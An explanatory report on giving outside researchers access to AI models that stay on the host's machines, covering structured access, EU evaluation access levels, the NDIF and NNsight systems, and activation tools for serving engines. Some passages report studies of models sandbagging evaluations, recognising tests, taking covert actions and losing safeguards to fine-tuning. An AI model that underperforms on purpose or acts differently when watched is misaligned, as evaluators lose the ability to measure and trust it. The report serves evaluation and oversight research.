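# Remote and On-Site Research Access to AI Models Whose Weights Stay with the Host

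## Why researchers need more than prompts, and why the weights stay put

Research access to an AI model is any arrangement that lets people outside the organization that owns it study how it works, test what it can do or retrain it for an experiment. For a long time academics hardly needed such arrangements, because they worked on models that anyone could download. Outsiders cannot download today's strongest commercial models, and some of the freely available ones are too large for a university laboratory to run. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes, several times the memory of a high-end graphics processor. In both cases researchers have to work with the model on someone else's machines, and the party that owns or rents those machines is the host.

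### What happens when a language model runs

A language model predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For example, "computation" may become "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens and computes new lists from the old ones. These intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the prompt.

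After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is a token's logit and *T*, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. If only two tokens were possible, with logits of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at *T* = 1. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next.

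The weights are the learned numbers inside the layers. They stay the same from prompt to prompt, and they determine what each layer does with its input. To set them, a developer chooses a loss, a quantity that is large when the model predicts badly, and computes its gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The developer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss (*w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, with *η* the step size) and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A form that takes less computation freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of extra ones, called a LoRA adapter.

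Researchers can also compute gradients for the input or the activations, instead of the weights, to find which change to a prompt would most increase the likelihood of a given answer. Many automated attacks use this calculation.

Black-box access lets a researcher see only what goes into a model and what comes out. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the researcher see and change everything, including the weights. It allows interventions, in which a researcher alters activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes.

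### What prompts can miss

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target as the score a model would reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. It also acknowledges that evaluators have no clear stopping point, since some further improvement is always possible. A prompt that draws out an ability proves that the ability exists, but when a prompt fails, it may simply have been the wrong prompt, as Nordby (2025) points out in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*.

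An evaluator who can only prompt a model can miss much of what it knows. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed models to do badly, then tried to recover the hidden performance. Under this instruction, Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where blind guessing earns about 25%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the score to 20%, and writing the opening of the answer for the model raised it to 28%. Combining five examples with switching off selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) gave 47%, and fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on correct answers gave 74%.

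*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic staged to study sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a password appeared in the prompt, and a second team had to find those two. Using prompts, transcripts and readings of the activations, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, which prompting had not done reliably. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were sandbagging.

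Fine-tuning does not always win. On Qwen3-32B, Niyigaba and colleagues got 73% from five examples in the prompt and only 57% from a LoRA adapter. Prompting also beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin on two password-locked Mistral models, which is hard to reconcile with the result from the contest. Both studies used models that people had made to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that came to underperform through its own reasoning might be harder to unlock. The case for deeper access is therefore modest. Nobody knows in advance which method will bring out a given model's best performance, and an evaluator confined to prompts cannot try the others.

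A second difficulty is that recent models sometimes recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. When researchers removed passages from the model's written reasoning that speculated about being in an evaluation, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary customers cannot make such an edit. Reading the reasoning also misses some cases of test recognition. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an analysis of activations found unspoken signs of it at a rate of 6.5%, while the written reasoning showed it at a rate of 0.8%. Apollo Research earns its income from evaluations and has an interest in wider access, but the figures come from the developers' own models, and the Mythos Preview figures come from Anthropic's own analysis.

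Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. An auditor with only queries can compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users and look for pandering, while one who can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can check whether the model represents the user's politics. If no classifier can recover the user's politics from the activations, that is much better evidence than a comparison of answers that the model's responses will not depend on it.

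Black-box testing is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the necessary minimum for an audit, because its results reflect how the system will behave in practice. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager found that being able to sample from a model was enough for many evaluations in use at the time. Such access is enough for studying a product's everyday behaviour, but estimating the worst a model could do after theft or retraining requires more.

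### Why owners keep the weights

If an owner shares a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run the model without paying and modify it without permission. Modification is the main concern for misuse, because much of what makes a model refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed these safeguards.

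The owner also cannot take a copy back. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes this central to its argument for hosting. It says that a developer who runs a model as a service can close an account or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, while a developer who has shared the files can do neither, and the recipients may share them further. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) adds that a single mistaken release anywhere creates a worldwide risk that lasts indefinitely.

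Releasing only part of a model works badly. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could not generate replies without that code, but as Shevlane notes, they could find a substitute online and then use the model in full.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep the weights. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface partly to make money and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered. Some concerns apply to research access even when the weights stay with the host. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists intellectual property theft, manipulation of the model and weaponisation by adversaries. Casper and colleagues respond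 that a developer's own employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than outside researchers, since competitors regularly hire them. Kembery and colleagues warn that excessive caution could delay safety research while models are still fairly harmless to study.

### The idea of structured access

The systems built to avoid this dilemma go back to Shevlane's proposal for structured access. He described a model as both information (a file one can copy) and a tool (something one can use), and argued that a host can let others use the tool without giving them the information. Structured access relies on two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, while modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering or rebuilding the model. For research, he proposed that an outsider upload a program that analyses the model's internals,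 and that the developer run it and return the results. He left open how deep such an analysis could go before it revealed enough to recreate the model. He responded to the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access.

Bucknall and Trager then asked what kinds of access researchers would use. They surveyed published safety research, interviewed AI researchers and sorted access into five groups: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background material such as training data and checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). Some interviewees had dropped lines of work because they lacked a suitable model. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, needed the most access, often requiring researchers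 both to read and to change activations. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", an interface with logits, fine-tuning, stable versions and families of related models. Access to activations was not among its core features. Interviewees disagreed about how soon interpretability would yield dependable evaluations, and Bucknall and Trager argued that the case for opening the internals depended on that progress.

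Casper and colleagues used the term "de facto white-box access" for arrangements that let a researcher run any white-box analysis indirectly but not copy the weights. In their comparison of methods, it supports everything that full access does except copying the weights, including gradient-based attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning. They suggested several ways to provide this access. For example, auditors could develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access, then submit the code to run on the real one. They could also work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. In 2024 this was more a specification than a product. Casper and colleagues considered it an open problem to design an interface that is both flexible and secure, not least because some outputs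 could let a user reconstruct the weights.

### Access levels and the European Code

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. That month, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, so that developers and evaluators could at least specify what access they were giving or getting. Each level includes the ones before it.

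| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, checkpoints, written reasoning, a version without harmlessness training, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, filter responses | Sampling settings, detailed methods of internal evaluations | At least 20 business days |
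| AL3 (white-box) | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, direct access to filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal evaluation reports | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 involves much more access than a paying customer gets. Definitions of grey-box and white-box access vary. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues had placed all fine-tuning at the de facto white-box level or above. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had yet tried AL3 on a closed model.

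The levels were designed to give specific meaning to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary means of complying with the AI Act published in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to what the European Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. Evaluators are to have adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients, logits and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The suggested time for most evaluations is 20 business days. For comparison, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

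How much access the Code calls for depends on the meaning of "appropriate", and its wording allows two readings. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, which makes access to activations and gradients optional. Four months later, Apollo Research argued that access to activations is already part of the state of the art wherever an evaluator can reasonably suspect sandbagging or test recognition, and that outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used.

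The same chapter requires developers to secure the weights with encryption, restrictions on copying and limits on the output rate of any interface with access to them. To satisfy both parts of the chapter, a developer needs a way to let outsiders work on a model without letting them take it away. For monitoring after release, the Code accepts access through a remote interface, on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies.

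### Four questions for any design

Access arrangements differ in who runs the researcher's code. In Shevlane's scheme, the developer runs it. NDIF, a research service, runs it on a model that many users share. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access like an employee's, can run it personally.

A host might let researchers submit only prompts, or training examples, or operations from a fixed list, or any program they write. Accepting a wider range of inputs allows more research methods, but also more ways to attack the host.

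A single test score that leaves the host gives away little about the model. Activations and gradients are far more useful to a researcher, and also to somebody trying to rebuild the model.

Each side has to trust the other. The host worries about theft or leaks by the researcher. The researcher has to trust that the host is running the promised model, unaltered, and is not reading the test questions to train on them.

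## NDIF: running researchers' experiments on a shared model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) puts Shevlane's proposal for research access into practice for models whose weights are public but which few universities can run. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed it with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, whose Delta machine supplies the graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers write experiments on their own computers with NNsight, a free library that extends PyTorch, a widely used Python toolkit for building neural networks. NDIF then runs the experiments on a shared copy of the model that it keeps in memory.

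Public weights are of little use to researchers who lack the hardware to run them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, although much stronger ones were available. In 2019 and 2020 the median open-weight release was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Some researchers probably prefer small models because they are easier to analyze, and the survey cannot separate that motive from a lack of hardware. But hardware is a real obstacle. Even a laboratory with high-end GPUs can handle only about 70 billion weights before it has to spread the model over several machines and adapt the experiment's code to that arrangement.

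### The intervention graph

Interpretability experiments usually insert a few lines of the researcher's code between the steps of a model's computation. Those lines normally sit inside the program that loads and runs the model, so whoever writes the experiment also has to run the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues separated writing the experiment from running the model by representing the experiment as a standalone object, which they call an intervention graph.

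The starting point is the model's own computation, drawn as a graph whose nodes are either values, such as a layer's output, or operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Arrows run from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces. In symbols the graph is *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*), where *V* is the set of values, *A* the set of operations and *E* the set of arrows. It contains no cycles, because no value can depend on itself.

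An intervention adds a second, small graph *C′* = (*V′*, *A′*, *E′*) made of the researcher's own values and operations. Two sets of arrows join it to the model:

- A getter carries a value from the model into one of the researcher's operations. It is a pair (*v*, *a′*), with *v* in *V* and *a′* in *A′*.
- A setter carries one of the researcher's values back into an operation of the model. It is a pair (*v′*, *a*), with *v′* in *V′* and *a* in *A*.

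The intervention graph is the union of all these small graphs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate it with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the prompt "The truth is the". The experiment sets three neurons in one of the middle layers to 10 at the last token of the prompt, which makes the model invert its meaning and continue with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". With the model loaded under the name `model` and the last matrix multiplication of that layer's feed-forward block under the name `block`, the whole experiment looks roughly like this:

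```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    block.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

The second line needs both kinds of arrow. A getter fetches the numbers entering the matrix multiplication, an operation in the researcher's graph overwrites three of them with 10, and a setter passes the altered list to the multiplication. The model then finishes its computation with the altered numbers. The third line needs only a getter, which fetches the final output and marks it for return. The system discards any value the researcher has not marked with `save` once no later step needs it. We can't learn much about how Llama represents truth from a single prompt, but the example shows that an experiment needs little code.

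The combined graph must not contain cycles, so for each getter (*v*, *a′*) and setter (*v′*, *a*) of an intervention, no path may lead from *a* to *v*, or from *v′* to *a′*. For example, a researcher cannot read the output of layer 20, double it and write it into layer 10 in a single pass, because layer 10 must run before layer 20 can produce that output. The researcher can instead save layer 20's output in one pass and insert the doubled value at layer 10 in a second.

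Because the graph is only a description, a researcher can save it as a text file, track its versions and send it to another machine. A second group can then rerun the experiment without rebuilding the first group's computing setup. The format supports reading and overwriting activations, accessing gradients, and all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations (a tensor is an array of numbers), which NNsight wraps. The published code samples show how to train a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 70B and a linear probe, a simple predictor that takes activations as input, on the 405-billion-weight version.

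### One request, from Python to the returned values

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight first downloads the model's configuration to the researcher's computer and builds a skeleton of the model, with the name and shape of every part but no weights. It then records each operation in the `with` block as a node of the intervention graph instead of running it immediately. NNsight can also use dummy tensors to check that the shapes fit, which catches many mistakes before the researcher sends the request.

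At the end of the block, NNsight converts the graph to JSON, a text format for structured data, and sends it to NDIF's web server. The server puts the graph in a queue for the requested model, and a router then sends it to the machines that hold that model.

A very large model does not fit on one GPU, so NDIF splits it into shards, each with a slice of the weights. The first shard receives the request and forwards it to the others, so every shard has the complete intervention graph. As the shards run the model together, hooks (functions that PyTorch calls when a part of the network starts or finishes) switch to the researcher's operations at the right points. If an operation needs a tensor that is split across several GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces, applies the operation to the whole tensor and distributes the result again. Researchers can therefore write their code as though the model were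 on a single device.

When the run ends, the first shard collects the saved values and stores them. It then notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads the values and fills in the variables. In the Llama example, `result` now holds the model's output scores, and the rest of the script can look up the most likely next word as usual.

### Sharing one copy among many users

NDIF saves money through co-tenancy, where several users' experiments share one loaded copy of a model. The danger is that one researcher's changes to the model, such as setting three neurons to 10, could alter the next researcher's results.

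NDIF's safeguards mainly protect users from each other. Theft is hardly a concern, because anyone with permission can download the weights anyway. The intervention graph provides most of the protection. An intervention lasts only for its request, and afterwards NNsight removes its hooks and leaves the model as it was. Users who want to alter weights work on a copy and cannot change the shared ones. NDIF also makes users respect each model's licence. To build a request, NNsight has to fetch the model's configuration from Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight models are published, and a publisher can restrict that download to approved users.

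In the published version, NDIF queued users' requests and ran a separate pass through the shared model for each one. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU, each requesting the output of a random layer on a prompt of at most 24 tokens. The median waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waiting times became less predictable. The team planned to batch several users' prompts into a single pass. Serving engines, the programs that commercial hosts use to run models for many customers, have long done this, and newer activation tools build on these engines.

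### Garcon and Petals

Two earlier systems made different choices about where the researcher's code should run. One was Garcon, which Anthropic built in 2021 for its own staff. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it let researchers attach any code they liked to a model on a remote cluster. Such code can interfere with anything else in the same process, so sharing a model would have been unsafe and every user needed a separate copy. That may be acceptable for a company with its own GPUs and trusted employees, but it would be unworkable for a public service hosting an 800-gigabyte model.

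Petals avoids the problem by keeping the researcher's code off the servers. Volunteers each host a few layers of a large model, and a prompt's activations pass from one volunteer's computer to the next. A researcher who wants to change the activations at some layer downloads them, changes them on their own computer and sends them back.

Sending activations to a researcher for editing and then back to the model is slow because they are large. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, the output of one layer of Llama 3.1 405B consists of 32 × 20 × 16,384 numbers, or 21 megabytes at two bytes per number. Over a link that carries 60 megabytes per second, transferring them takes about a third of a second in each direction for every layer the researcher wants to edit. NDIF instead sends the researcher's instructions, which are tiny, to the server that holds the activations.

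### How NNsight runs code now

NNsight has changed a good deal since the paper. According to the project's page for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, users write ordinary Python inside the block, as if they already had the model's internal values. NNsight's guide for AI coding agents explains the mechanism. The library captures the block's source code before Python can run it, compiles it into a function and starts that function in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code requests a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer. A hook then passes the real tensor to the thread, and the model waits until the code requests another value or finishes. Because the thread and the model take turns, they never work on the same tensor at once.

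This makes some experiments easier to write. For instance, researchers can now use an ordinary `if` statement to intervene only when an activation is large. That was awkward with a recorded graph, because NNsight recorded the graph before the activation existed.

The rule against cycles has been replaced by a requirement that code request values in the order the model computes them. A researcher who asks for layer 5 and then layer 2 gets an error or a program that hangs, because layer 2 has already run. For gradients the order is reversed, because the model computes them from the last layer to the first.

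For remote runs, the guide lists the stages of a request: received, queued, dispatched to the model, running and completed. Anything the code prints comes back as a log message. Users can also submit a job, carry on working and collect the result later. Since January 2026, a status display has shown how long a request spends at each stage, according to NNsight's *Releases* (2026).

Researchers can bundle several passes into a session, which NDIF treats as one request with a single wait in the queue. The guide's example takes an activation from the prompt "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and inserts it into the same sentence about Shaquille O'Neal, to see whether the model changes its answer from basketball to soccer. The server uses the activation in the second pass without sending it to the researcher. Sessions save a lot of waiting when an experiment needs hundreds of passes, as in training.

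The new design weakens one of the original arguments that sharing is safe. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues could contrast NDIF, which ran a graph of known operations, with Garcon, which ran arbitrary code. A server that runs ordinary Python from strangers is closer to Garcon, and it has to confine that code by other means, such as isolating each job or restricting which functions it can call. If a host kept secret weights on the same machines, their security would depend heavily on how well that confinement works.

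### What the benchmarks measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NDIF on activation patching, a standard interpretability method. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other to find out where the model stores a piece of information. In their code sample, one prompt is "The Louvre is located in the city of", which the model would normally complete with "Paris". When the researcher replaces one activation with its counterpart from a sentence about the Colosseum, the answer becomes "Rome".

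For the benchmark they patched a batch of 32 sentences in which the model has to work out who received something. They used eight OPT models, an older open-weight family from Meta, ranging from 125 million to 66 billion weights. Each model ran in two ways on the same type of hardware, a machine with four H100 GPUs. In one condition the researcher had the machine to themselves and had to load the model first, and in the other NDIF already had it loaded. Five of the eight sizes give the picture, with times in seconds:

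| OPT model | Loading, own machine | Set-up, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

Loading time on the researcher's own machine grows almost in proportion to the model's size, while NDIF's set-up always takes less than half a second. Communicating with NDIF adds a delay to each patching run. The paper calls this delay roughly constant, and it stays between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds for models with up to 30 billion weights, but it reaches 0.85 seconds at 66 billion.

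According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, remote execution pays off from about 3 billion weights, but this holds only if the time to load the model is counted. Patching alone was faster on the researcher's own machine at every model size. With loading included, NDIF was already faster at 1.3 billion weights.

How much time NDIF saves therefore depends on how many experiments a researcher runs before unloading the model. For a model with 66 billion weights, NDIF saves about 23 seconds at the start but adds 0.85 seconds to every batch. After 28 batches, a researcher with four H100s would have finished sooner by running the model locally, unless they grouped the work into sessions. Few academics have four H100s to themselves, and for the rest, the alternative to a 405-billion-weight model on NDIF is usually a much smaller model.

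The choice of software matters less. On a researcher's own machine, with models of up to 8 billion weights, NNsight was about as fast as TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit, three other libraries for editing activations. TransformerLens took about three times as long to load the two larger models, probably because it first converts the weights to its own format.

To compare NDIF with Petals, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed private copies of both systems on a server with one GPU and connected to it over a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. The two systems were about equally fast when they ran the model without any intervention and returned the final activations. In activation patching, NDIF was much faster, because Petals had to send activations to the client and back, while NDIF edited them on the server and returned only a score for each prompt. The test compares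 the two designs fairly, but it doesn't show how Petals performs as people use it, with layers spread over volunteers' computers and home internet connections.

### The European pilot

NDIF gives computing time to researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, but anyone can install the software on their own hardware. A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did so. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's pilot, which ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The group received 29 applications and picked 16 researchers from seven European countries.

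The main server had eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights used five of them, a version with 8 billion weights used two, and GPT-2 small used the last one. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights and needs less than a gigabyte, but the software could not put two models on the same GPU, so most of that GPU's memory stayed empty.

Use grew slowly, peaking at more than 700 requests in a day near the end of the pilot. The server handled most requests, with occasional freezes and errors. Models that spanned several GPUs sometimes crashed when different processes tried to use the same weights. Users complained most about downloads, because retrieving saved activations could take up to half an hour. Several wanted to run consecutive steps in a single job on the server, such as selecting the most active neurons and then training a probe on them,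 which would have left much less to download.

About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10 to 30% of their time, and another third estimated 30 to 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants responded. The percentages are consistent with as few as six people, so I would not rely heavily on them. The participants' choice of models is more informative. They mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-weight model, which many laboratories could run themselves, and only occasionally used the largest one. The pilot shows that a small university can set up the software and that researchers will use it, but it provides much less evidence about experiments on models that researchers could not run themselves.

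The group also tried to move the system to a conventional supercomputer at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, which had eight AMD GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Switching from Nvidia's chips to AMD's was fairly easy. The supercomputer's rules caused more trouble, because they gave each job a fixed amount of time, whereas a service like NDIF has to stay on and wait for requests. They also did not allow the container software that NDIF relies on. Europe's public supercomputers could supply the computing power for such a service, but they would have to change how they schedule work.

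### Which models NDIF hosts

NDIF serves only open-weight models. In 2026 its selection centred on Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to NDIF's *Get Started*, and access was free for anyone with an account. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. The service can load other models, including checkpoints, on demand.

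Memory is scarce even on NDIF's shared service. In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* labelled the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 "warm", which presumably means that NDIF had to load them before use. The service had one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six smaller machines with four A40s each. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per weight, but not for DeepSeek-R1 at the same time. When a large model is not already loaded, researchers lose part of the speed advantage that NDIF had in the benchmarks.

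NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or its library. Its models are some way behind the state of the art, however, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and the most capable models of late 2026 are closed. Researchers can use NDIF to study how large language models work in general, but not to check for anything hidden in a particular commercial model.

### What its authors say about closed models

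Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to models like GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation. They consider it technically feasible for companies to offer the same interface while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. Bau, the project's leader, had set out a longer-term plan a few months earlier in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024). In that plan, the publicly funded service is a pilot meant to establish a standard that companies or regulators could later use for safety audits. Different hosts would offer the same interface, with some specialising in protecting closed models and others acting as neutral parties that compete with neither the model's owner nor its users.

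Bau's main technical protection against theft is an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the host's machines. Models are huge and experiment results can be small, so with a tight enough cap, a thief would need the whole service's bandwidth for months or years to copy a model, and a watchful host would notice. This protection depends on researchers doing their analysis on the server and downloading very little.

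The European pilot suggests that they do not work like that yet. A closed model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would occupy 810 gigabytes. To stretch copying it over a year, the host would have to limit all users' combined downloads to 2.2 gigabytes a day. A single researcher who saved the output of all 126 layers for 32 prompts of 20 tokens would need 2.6 gigabytes. Sessions and server-side analysis can shrink such downloads to a few kilobytes, but researchers would have to plan their experiments around the cap. The cap also would not reduce the separate risk that someone could infer weights from the activations they are allowed to see.

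Anyone who doubts NDIF's results can download the same weights and rerun the experiment elsewhere, at least for the smaller models. Users would lose this safeguard with a closed model hosted by the company that owns it, and only that company could tell them whether they were studying the version it sells.

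## Reading and steering activations inside a serving engine

vLLM, a free and widely used serving engine, runs one copy of a model for many customers at once and leaves little of the GPUs' time unused. Interpretability tools have mostly run on slower software made for experiments. If researchers could read and change activations inside an engine like vLLM, they could study much larger models, and a developer could give them access through the kind of software it already runs for customers. But the techniques that make these engines fast also hide the numbers researchers want.

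### What makes the internals hard to reach

*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes three obstacles, one of which is continuous batching. For each pass through the model, the engine builds a new batch from newly arrived prompts and answers in progress, and puts all the tokens in one table, with a row for each. It may also split a long prompt over several passes. Suppose user A sends a six-token prompt while the model is writing answers for B and C. Rows 0 to 5 belong to A, row 6 to B and row 7 to C. In the next pass A needs only one row, so B moves up to row 1, and row 6 may hold part of a new user's prompt. A tool that saved row 6 on every pass would therefore mix activations from different users.

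CUDA graphs are the second obstacle. Normally the CPU launches each GPU operation separately, which takes time. When vLLM starts up, it runs the model on dummy inputs of several batch sizes and records the sequence of GPU operations, then replays the recording for real requests. Replay uses the same memory addresses and array sizes every time and involves no Python. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) points out that replay therefore skips the Python hooks that NNsight and similar tools rely on. An engine can run without CUDA graphs, but more slowly.

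The third is FlashAttention. An attention head computes softmax(*QKᵀ*/√*d*)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row per token and *d* is the length of a row in *K*. The softmax produces the attention scores, which are the weights each token gives to every earlier one. For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, each head has a table of 256 million scores. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so storing all their scores at two bytes each would take 524 gigabytes. FlashAttention avoids this by working through the table in small blocks, adding each block's contribution to the result and discarding its scores, so there is no full table to read afterward.

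Researchers can get wrong results even from values that the engine stores. They most often want the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its results. In vLLM's version of Llama-type models, each layer leaves its last addition for the next layer to perform, so that the GPU can combine two steps into one. Each layer therefore passes on two tensors, and Khatri warns that a simple hook would pick up only the first, the output of the feed-forward block. The experiment would run without an error but return the wrong numbers. Khatri's library adds the two tensors, and its tests compare the result with that of a slower, simpler program.

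### How vLLM-Lens handles a request

The UK AI Security Institute published *vLLM-lens* (Cooney, 2026), a vLLM plugin that lets users read and steer the residual stream. Its developers wanted to study the largest open-weight models. Researchers had found signs that GLM-5, which has about 750 billion weights, games evaluations and that the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 recognises them, but had not found these signs in smaller models. The developers also wanted to question a model and read its activations in the same session. Until then, researchers commonly generated text with vLLM and then loaded the model again in Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open-weight models.

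A request to vLLM-Lens is an ordinary request for text with a few extra settings:

```
extra_args = {
    "output_residual_stream": [20, 40],
    "apply_steering_vectors": [
        SteeringVector(activations=v, layer_indices=[20],
                       scale=4.0, position_indices=[7])
    ],
}
```

With the first setting, the plugin returns the residual stream at layers 20 and 40. The second steers the model by changing the activation *h* at layer 20, at one token position, to *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the strength. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) uses a common method to compute *v*, which is to record an activation with and without some behaviour, subtract one from the other and scale the difference to length 1.

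The plugin intercepts the request before vLLM processes it, installs its hooks if they are not yet in place, and sends any steering vectors to the worker processes, usually one per GPU. During each pass, it finds the request's rows in the mixed batch using two lists that vLLM keeps, one with the row where each request begins and one with the requests' names in the same order. In the example above, the first list would be 0, 6, 7, 8 (the last number marks the end of the table) and the second would be A, B, C. If the user had requested steering for B, the plugin would add the vector only to row 6.

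Large models need several GPUs, and each layer's weights may be split among them. After the GPUs combine their partial results, each holds a copy of the same residual stream. Steering has to change every copy, or the GPUs would continue with different numbers, but reading one copy is enough. The plugin moves the activations it reads into the computer's main memory and compresses them without loss. When the answer is complete, it collects them, discards any from the few extra tokens that vLLM often computes, and attaches the rest to the response.

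Researchers can send steering vectors and receive activations over an ordinary web connection, so they don't need to work on the machine that runs the model. The plugin also works with Inspect, the institute's framework for running evaluations. One of the plugin's examples uses an activation oracle, a model fine-tuned to describe in words what an activation contains. The researcher records an activation in one request and inserts it as a steering vector in a second, which runs the same model with the oracle's LoRA adapter.

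### How fast it is

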